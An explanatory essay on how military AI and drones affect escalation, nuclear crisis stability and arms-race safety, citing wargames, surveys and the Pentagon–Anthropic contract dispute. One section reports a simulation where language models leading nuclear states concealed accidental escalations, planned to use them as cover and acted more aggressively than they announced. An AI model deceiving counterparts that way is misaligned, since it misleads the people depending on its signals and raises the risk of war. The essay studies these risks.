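| Force used | Approval when success is unlikely | Approval when success is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 16% | 53% |
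| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 40% | 77% |

People preferred drones in both cases, but they cared more about success. They were more willing to send troops who would probably win than drones that would probably fail. This weakens the idea that casualties are mainly what holds governments back. It also somewhat supports the claim that better weapons are more dangerous, because they would both reduce the attacker's losses and raise its chances of winning.

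How dangerous a clash becomes depends greatly on how the other side responds. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg describes wargames he ran in 2017 with 28 people who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners helping a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams were told that it was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed plane whose four crew members had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

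All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams chose steps such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. They joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that lost a crew planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, even though they knew this could widen the conflict.

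Seven games are too few for statistical analysis, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference. Real events have sometimes followed the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

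These results support the first half of the argument about autonomous weapons, that they make force easier to use, but count against the second half, that small clashes between major powers will tend to grow. However, the players in the wargames showed restraint after losing a machine, and the experiments give no reason to expect the same restraint from a country whose soldiers have been killed by a drone. The games also had no live opponent who could hit back, and every team played the American side.

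Restraint has another drawback, because a state that expects no retaliation may shoot at drones more freely. Amer Alnajar, reviewing Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution*, notes that the officers surveyed for it were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian drone than an equally threatening crewed jet. Drones may therefore lead to more incidents, each less likely to escalate. Alnajar complains that the book never combines the two effects. If, for example, drones tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each led to serious fighting, serious fighting would be 50 per cent more common. If they only doubled the number of incidents, the two effects would cancel out.

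*How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (MIT News, 2025) reports Lin-Greenberg's concern that drones could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when the potential losses seem small. He considers the effect of greater autonomy an open question. Another of his findings suggests that autonomy could make people less forgiving. Security experts were more likely to retaliate when a rival's use of AI led to an error that killed their troops than when a human analyst made the error, according to Ken Shulman, who profiled Lin-Greenberg for MIT. Lin-Greenberg suspects that they were angry with the rival for leaving a life-or-death decision to a machine.

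### Less time to decide

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act before an opponent can respond. In a conventional war fought at that speed, a nuclear-armed state might fear losing before its leaders could decide carefully whether to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that this fear could push states towards two policies. One is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. The other is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions.

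A frightened state might adopt each policy because it makes it harder for a rival to prevent retaliation. But each is dangerous even if sensors never give false alarms. Some missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so a warning system could correctly detect incoming missiles and leaders would still have only minutes to guess what was on them. Some satellites and communications networks also serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If an attacker disabled one to win a conventional battle, the victim might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to follow. Under pre-delegation, a field commander who knew little about the rest of the war could have to make that judgment.

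The Soviet Union developed a partly automated nuclear launch system called Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand". By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a precedent for automated launch decisions, which might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

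This can happen even if no state wants a faster war. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) compares the problem to automated trading. Firms that trade in milliseconds have an advantage over slower ones, so others follow, which can cause a "flash crash" in which prices suddenly plunge. Stock exchanges can halt trading when that happens because a regulator can force everyone to stop, but nobody can force warring states to do the same. Each army may automate more of its operations to keep up, until its forces are fighting faster than political leaders can give orders. Automation on this scale would go well beyond the systems that already defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

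AI could also give leaders more time to think by recognising a missile launch sooner than human analysts could. The gain is limited because AI cannot slow the missile down. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need five of them to confirm the launch, even a perfect system saves only five minutes, though those minutes could matter a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so a quick defeat need not make them panic. It also predicts that leaders will resist giving up control over their most destructive weapons. That resistance seems more likely to stop them from handing launch decisions to a machine than to stop pre-delegation, which keeps a human in charge, though not the top leader.

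### Is there an AI arms race?

Rival states may also build up their forces because each fears what the other is building. Scharre argues that this does not meet the usual definition of an arms race, though politicians and journalists often call it one. In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by the rivalry between them. Spending normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10 per cent and could grow by as much as 25. By one estimate, the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its defence budget.

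On those figures, Scharre was right. But it would be very hard for AI spending alone to meet Wallace's definition. The United States would have had to add $70 billion, 14 times what it was spending on AI, to raise a $700 billion budget by 10 per cent in one year. Software is cheap compared with warships, so AI could transform two rival armies without much effect on their total budgets. The estimate is also too old to show whether there is a race in 2026. Even a sharp rise in total defence spending since then would not prove one, because governments also buy ships and shells for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as the war in Ukraine.

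Scharre considers the competition a security dilemma that could leave every state worse off even without a surge in spending. For example, by the end of the First World War, Germany had developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered as a result, and neither side gained a significant advantage. Scharre also worries that states will field systems before testing them properly if they believe they are in a race.

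AI may make rival states' fears of each other harder to calm, because they cannot count it as they can count ships or missiles. A government that sees its rival buy 1,000 drones does not know whether the software can coordinate them in an attack or barely keeps them in the air. If it assumes they can coordinate and buys 2,000 of its own, its rival faces the same uncertainty about a larger force.

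Many officials worry more about falling behind. If one country held back while its rival pressed ahead, the rival might become strong enough to attack it or make demands. The industrial revolution gives this fear some historical support. Scharre notes that Europe, China and India had similar levels of industry per person in 1790. By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent of the world's manufactured goods, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of its land. Making a rival less secure is also not always a mistake. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that arming can sometimes be rational even if the rival arms in response, and a stronger defence can deter an attack.

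But the countries that Europe conquered did not have nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power over Russia on matters for which Russia would risk nuclear war. A state that can reliably retaliate can therefore fall some way behind in AI without giving in to its rival on vital matters. The case for racing is much stronger if AI could take away the ability to retaliate, as the Foundation for American Innovation fears a large gap in capability might.

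Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all already seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, including by deploying more strategic weapons. AI is not the only cause of their doubts, but a state that fears for its launchers can respond by building more. In the invented example, a state with 1,000 launchers would keep ten on average even if its rival had a 99% chance of destroying each one. Its retaliation would be secure again, but the rival would have 900 more missiles to worry about.

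## How does a malfunction become a crisis between states?

A malfunction becomes a crisis between states only if another government notices what the machine did, decides what it meant and acts on that belief. Sisson sets out these steps in a model written for an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. A malfunction can also kill people without causing an international crisis, as the Patriot battery's error did in 2003.

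The model has four phases. In the initiation phase, an AI system fails or a government uses one dangerously. The system then takes an action that another state can observe. The action has an effect, such as deaths or damaged equipment. In the response phase, the harmed state may limit the damage, fight the forces it holds responsible, or retaliate.

For the first phase, Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure and four kinds of government use. From outside, they can be very hard to tell apart. If a supply ship's radar screen goes blank while another country's drone circles overhead, any of the seven could be the reason.

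| Kind of initiation | How it could blank the ship's radar |
|---|---|
| Failure: an error in the AI that engineers can identify | The drone's software mistakes the radar for a missile's and jams it |
| Failure: an error in the AI that nobody can identify | The drone jams the radar and its makers never find out why |
| Failure: natural distortion of a signal | A solar storm corrupts the drone's readings and it reacts by jamming |
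| Use: intentional disruption | The drone's government orders the jamming |
| Use: intentional destruction | The drone's government wrecks the radar with a cyberattack |
| Use: accidental or unauthorised disruption | An operator turns on the jammer by mistake |
| Use: accidental or unauthorised destruction | A junior officer launches the cyberattack without permission |

The ship's crew sees the same blank screen in every case, and even the drone's own government may not know at first which of these happened. Government "use" here includes an operator's mistake as well as deliberate policy, even if no government wanted the result.

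### A jammed radar

The incident traced here through all four phases is invented, but its setting is realistic. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop exercise, set about six years ahead, in which the United States and China confronted each other in the South China Sea with large forces of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. AI ran some of these systems and people ran others by remote control, and remote control sharply limits what an operator can perceive.

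Suppose two nuclear-armed states claim the same reef. One sends a ship at night to supply its outpost there, and the other sends a drone to follow the ship. The drone carries a jammer, which its software can switch on without human approval if it detects a radar guiding a missile. The ship has a new navigation radar that was missing from the software's training data. The software misidentifies it as a missile-guidance radar and starts jamming.

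The crew on the bridge sees a foreign drone and a radar screen full of noise. The captain knows that armed forces often jam radars just before they attack. While the crew tries to fix the problem, the ship runs down a fishing boat and four people drown.

The captain shoots down the drone. The captain's government sends two warships and sets their air defences to fire automatically. Meanwhile, the drone's government reads its own records, which show that a missile radar locked on to the drone, that the drone defended itself and that the ship destroyed it. Engineers might need weeks to discover that the first entry is wrong. Until then, each government can honestly believe that the other started the fight.

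Sisson points out that such responses create new opportunities for AI systems to fail. If the drone's government sends a second drone to look for the wreckage, that drone will fly towards two warships whose defences no longer require a human decision.

The ship's government will interpret the jamming in light of what it already feared. In a tense week, it might put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent. Suppose it also thinks an attacker would jam the radar 80 per cent of the time, and a drone would do so by mistake 1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. The chance of an attack with jamming is then 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.016, and the chance of mistaken jamming without an attack is 0.98 × 0.01, or 0.0098. Once the jamming starts, the government's estimate of the chance of an attack would therefore rise from 2 per cent to 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.0098), or about 62 per cent.

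| Situation | Chance of attack before the jamming | Chance of jamming by mistake | Chance of attack after the jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Tense | 2% | 1% | 62% |
| Tense, with a more reliable drone | 2% | 0.1% | 94% |

A malfunction that would be a nuisance in a calm week looks like the start of a war in a tense one. The last row shows a drawback of reliability. If a system is known to make few mistakes, a rival has less reason to believe that any particular incident was a mistake. Reliability still helps overall in this example, because mistakes become ten times rarer.

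If the drone's government finds the error and apologises, its rival may not believe it, because a government that had jammed the radar on purpose might say the same thing. A hotline would deliver the apology quickly but would not make it believable. The government could offer the drone's software as proof, but that would show its rival how the drone recognises a missile radar. Colin Kahl, replying to Sisson, warns more generally that it is hard even to observe whether a drone contains AI, and that the openness needed to reassure a rival may expose real weaknesses.

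Governments may also have to respond before they know what happened. A commentary by RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that even reliable systems can put governments under pressure to take visible action too early. It recommends that crisis procedures separate quiet or reversible steps, such as an internal alert, from visible military movements. In the example, the ship's government could have put its warships on alert in port, so that the drone's government would not have had to interpret an approaching fleet.

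Sun Chenghao, who also replied to Sisson, notes that real crises seldom come from a single machine failure or one side's conduct alone, and more often involve several parties misreading each other. The model is useful for finding the points at which someone could stop a crisis, but Sisson does not offer it as a forecast and says that nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered crisis.

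### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

A warning system can also mislead a state about a rival that has done nothing. The best-known case is the false alarm from the Soviet satellite system Oko on 26 September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov disbelieved. The system registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as American missile launches. Forden, Podvig and Postol write on armscontrol.ru that Petrov received five warnings, one after another, as different clouds caught the light.

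Petrov expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, so he decided that nobody would start one with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar was more reliable and would have picked up real missiles minutes later, but it showed nothing unusual.

In Sisson's terms, the cause was natural distortion of a signal. A person doubted the machine and had an independent way to check it, so the sequence stopped before any response that Washington could see. This case is easier than the jammed radar because nobody had to persuade a rival of anything.

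It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) suggests that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had reported an attack. However, the Soviet Union had organised its forces mainly to absorb a nuclear strike and then retaliate, so its leaders did not have to fire before the missiles landed. The General Staff also seems to have been calling Petrov for information, so it may have received the warnings automatically.

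An officer with an AI warning system might find it harder to reason as Petrov did, partly because the system would be opaque, a problem *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) also warns about. Petrov could see that the reported attack was implausibly small. A model trained on simulated attacks might produce a more convincing false alarm, because it would have learned what a large attack should look like.

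Schwartz and Horowitz report that another Soviet computer program, VRYAN, did contribute to a scare that year, in which the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. The program was meant to assess the risk of an American first strike, but its makers fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its output then seemed to be independent support for those beliefs.

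### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

Real cases are too few to show how often a rival would mistake an accident for an attack. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied the problem in a simulation where language models led two nuclear-armed states. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one having more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army.

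On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls a signal, and chose its actual action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored them from minus 95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

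Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even one as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of an accident, depending on how great a risk of miscalculation the model had reported. In an accident, the simulation replaced the chosen action with an action one to three steps higher. The side that had the accident learned that the action was unintended, but its opponent saw only the action.

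Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games (86 per cent), on a total of 46 turns. This rate doesn't show how often real systems fail, because it depends on the odds Payne chose and on how often the models made nuclear moves. If each nuclear move had a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, a game with 20 such moves would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one.

After an accidental escalation, the models could have told their opponents that it was unintended. The simulation prompted them to consider doing so, but none of them ever did. Some planned to use the confusion. Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". GPT-5.2 and Gemini each reasoned that it might gain an advantage by seeming more reckless than it was.

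The models treated their opponents' accidents as evidence of character. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote of its opponent's "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the common human error of attributing what others do to their personality and overlooking their circumstances. But assuming intent was often the better guess. The briefing for one side described the other side's leader as erratic, and opponents often deliberately went further than they had signalled. In the middle of the scale, 70 per cent of Claude's actions were more aggressive than it had announced. An honest explanation of an accident might therefore have failed.

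In two games, both against Gemini, an accident turned a move by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. In one, GPT-5.2's regime would fall if it lost, and the deadline was one turn away. It chose several tactical nuclear strikes, scored at 725, and described them as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident raised this by three steps to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, scored at 1,000. In the other game, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, scored at 950, one step below all-out war.

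An accident was therefore the immediate cause both times, but only because GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far. An accidental rise of three steps from a diplomatic protest would have led only to economic sanctions. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
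|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Once one side had escalated, the other rarely backed down. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Simulated accidents therefore tended to occur in crises where the next move would be another escalation.

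Some of this aggression came from the design of the game. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, which decided the winner. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". A model acting on those instructions had little reason to explain an accident or offer a concession.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game, but in only 17 per cent of the open-ended ones. This suggests that a model that seems restrained in one test may be dangerous under time pressure. However, as Payne acknowledges, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as the fear of a first strike. The simulation therefore cannot fully separate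 the effect of time pressure from that of believing defeat would be fatal.

Twenty-one games is also a small sample, especially since language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested. Most importantly, no human teams played the same game, so nobody knows whether people would have admitted to their accidents or used fewer nuclear weapons.

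Other war games have produced mixed results on whether AI is more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues found that models matched human experts on some choices and were more aggressive on others. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the people were more aggressive. They threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while the AI system's recommendations were mostly defensive.

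### Crises at machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research organisation RAND, used a wargame to examine machine-speed escalation. The game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems.

In RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead author Yuna Wong said the team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. In the game, the fighting escalated until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that players showed restraint after losing a drone but not after losing a crew. It also shows how a clash between machines can escalate to human deaths, and so end that restraint, before leaders have decided whether they want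 a war.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong recalled that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. In the jammed-radar example, a human captain might see that a warship has turned away and hold fire, while an automatic defence system might register only that the ship is still within range.

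This was an exploratory study built around one wargame. The designers of any such game decide how its imaginary machines behave, so the result shows a possible course of events but not how likely it is. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which draws on crisis games with experienced players, found less reason to think that AI changes the perceived danger. It expects the balance of AI capabilities between rivals to have little effect on how risky a crisis seems to them. It still warns that attacking a rival's algorithms is dangerous, because a state that suddenly cannot see what is happening may fear the worst. If that state has an automated launch system, the attack could even trigger it.

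The players in the RAND game also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A player who gave the systems more autonomy was accepting a greater risk of an unplanned clash, and wanted the other side to know it.

### Threats that leave the decision to a machine

The idea behind such signals comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because the other driver can then avoid a crash only by swerving. Handing a launch decision to a computer could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way.

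Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with surveys in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read that Putin had explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions Putin kept the final decision to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft.

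In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, people put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat 12 percentage points higher on average when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying Russia when the threat was automated, compared with 11 per cent when it was not. A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording and no longer stressed that a computer would have the final say. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

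The survey of 117 members of Parliament gave a different result. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer was in control, yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when there was no human to reason with, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

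These answers concern an imaginary crisis, and a real government would have advisers, allies and more time to argue. The effect on the MPs was also modest. Still, that effect gives a state a possible motive to reduce human control on purpose, even if its leaders know that the system could fail. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend this, and they found that explicit nuclear threats, with or without automation, can work against the state that makes them. Such threats made the British public more willing to raise defence spending and led it to see Russia as more dangerous.

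A government trying to frighten its rival may even welcome the fear that an automated system could malfunction. In the first survey, members of the public thought accidental nuclear use was 13 percentage points more likely with the automated system, though the MPs saw no significant difference. But if the system did fail, the government making the threat would face the same danger as its rival.

The surveys also assumed that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, a rival might suspect that Putin could secretly switch it off. To remove that doubt, a government would have to give up its ability to intervene, and no officer could then stop a launch if sunlight on clouds was mistaken for incoming missiles.

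## Does rivalry make military AI less safe?

Rivalry can turn a malfunction into a crisis, and it may also make malfunctions more likely. A government that fears falling behind may field a system before its engineers have finished testing it, and a company that wants the contract may offer a system that isn't ready. If so, better relations between states would also reduce malfunctions.

### A model of the race

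*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this argument. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety effort, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

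A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team builds a working AI, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, and both know this. With no competitor, the stronger team would choose complete safety. In a race, complete safety would give it a score of 0.4, and the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.6. If enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing to the weaker team, so it will keep cutting as long as it has a chance of winning. The stronger team can be sure of winning only if it cuts its own safety to 0.4. Its score is then 1.0, which the weaker team cannot beat even with no precautions. At that level of safety, the chance of disaster is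 60 per cent.

If enmity is 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety at 0.8, for a score of 0.6. To win, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, which would give it an expected payoff of less than 0.4. It can expect 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, if it lets the stronger team win, so it stops cutting safety. The chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

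The full model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety, s, by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. With enmity e, winning is worth es more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds ε/n to the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

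For e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. In the model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But if enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a weak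 team that gambles is unlikely to beat many others.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first AI decides everything, that safety always slows development at a fixed rate, and that each race has only one possible disaster. Military competition could be more dangerous than the race in the model because both sides field their weapons, so the loser's unsafe drones can cause an accident too. But it could also be less dangerous, because an army that comes second with a good drone can still use it, so it has less to gain from rushing, and it can learn from small failures. The model identifies conditions under which cutting safety would be rational, without showing that governments actually do it.

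### Pressure from competitors

Uber's fatal crash in 2018 involved a similar trade-off. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber said it had switched off emergency braking to make erratic driving less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also point to commercial pressure, since Uber was reportedly considering cutting the whole self-driving unit. If that pressure mattered, then in the model's terms Uber gave up safety effort (the emergency braking) for a higher score (a smoother ride). This could happen without anyone at Uber wanting a dangerous car. The crash shows that engineers may give up a safety feature they know about, though one case can't show how often companies make such choices.

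Armies face a pressure that Uber did not, because their competitors may attack them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* traces the appeal of fighting at "machine speed" to Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence. Work has also warned that if rivals field weapons that act at this speed, the United States may have to follow. A government would then give up human checks because its rival already has, even if it never wanted to be first. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot cannot stop a swarm of drones that arrives in five. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a rival's drones are autonomous or remotely controlled, so a government could remove its own checks to match a capability that doesn't exist.

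### Have safety standards already fallen?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an AI arms race with China has lowered the safety standards people accept for military AI. They compare AI with nuclear engineering. During the Cold War, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed methods for weighing a technology's dangers against what a society would tolerate. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

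Engineers still set numerical limits for safety-critical systems. On one scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a safety function at the lowest level may fail up to one in ten times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than one in 10,000. A function that worked 95 per cent of the time would reach only the lowest level.

Khlaaf and Myers West complain that governments have agreed no such limits for AI, and that AI companies and safety organisations have set vaguer standards instead. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. Developers now use the term for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining "catastrophe" or giving a probability. They also rely on tests of general ability, which are poor evidence of whether a model can do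 a particular military job. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They cite an article co-written by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as one example of arms-race rhetoric.

The paper is more convincing about how people talk about safety than about how often systems fail. One of its main examples of poorly tested AI in combat is Israel's use of language models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, even though such models are less accurate in Arabic. That is a serious concern, but Israel was fighting a war, and competition with China does little to explain its choices. Starr's work also complicates the argument, because engineers developed strict nuclear standards during a real arms race, so rivalry may put pressure on safety standards without always lowering them.

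More direct evidence appeared in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, adopted a new AI strategy. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race and tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", in which an AI system does not fully do what its users want. He wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also tells officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, certification, hiring and contracting, and a new board can waive any requirement that the law does not impose. The Daily Signal's *Hegseth Declares War on Pentagon Bureaucracy* quotes Hegseth explaining that America had been running "a peacetime science fair" while potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race".

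So a senior official has openly accepted less safety and given rivalry as the reason. This does not yet show that the systems are less safe, since some waivers may only save paperwork. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. If Michael is right, some of the caution the strategy removes was excessive.

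### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". That phrase was central to a public dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The company wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to autonomous weapons mainly because the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Amodei added that such weapons lack the judgment of trained troops and would need oversight that does not yet exist. Amodei accepted that they might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make them more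 reliable. The objection to mass surveillance was that it is incompatible with democratic values, however well the software works.

The government's public reasons were mostly about authority. In a post quoted in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Hegseth demanded access to the models for "every LAWFUL purpose" and accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. President Trump, quoted by Breaking Defense, accused the company of trying to make the military obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. The Pentagon also denied intending to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions, though Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) notes that the two sides may have defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently.

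Both sides had competition in mind. In his strategy, Hegseth treats limits on lawful use as an obstacle in a race. Amodei also wanted to use AI to defeat "autocratic adversaries", but argued that the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The two sides were largely answering different questions, one about who should decide how the armed forces use a model and the other about whether the model is reliable enough for that use. Elected officials could be entitled to make the decision even if they choose a use for which the model is too unreliable.

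After the talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The government used two separate legal powers to do this (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked that court's full bench to reconsider (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). These cases are about the limits of the government's power, so they will not settle whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

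The dispute also shows why one supplier's safety limits may not restrain an army for long. By January, the Pentagon was offering its staff a version of Google's Gemini. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth had announced it would also add Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. A customer with several suppliers can choose the one that sets the fewest conditions. Still, Anthropic kept its exceptions at the risk of losing the contract, so competition does not make every supplier drop its limits.

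### Are armies cautious buyers?

Armies also have a strong reason not to buy unsafe AI, because they have to fight with it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* emphasises that militaries want their systems to work, and gives examples of caution. The US Air Force chose not to pursue an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber. The general in charge of its bombers, Robin Rand, liked having a "man in the loop", especially on an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons. Armies can also be too cautious. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were ready for use, and their army probably fought worse as a result.

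This challenges an important assumption of the race model. If unreliable weapons lose battles, testing strengthens an army's position, and the army has less to gain from skipping it. An army whose drones recognise 60 per cent of enemy tanks is hardly ahead of one that waits six months longer for drones that recognise 95 per cent.

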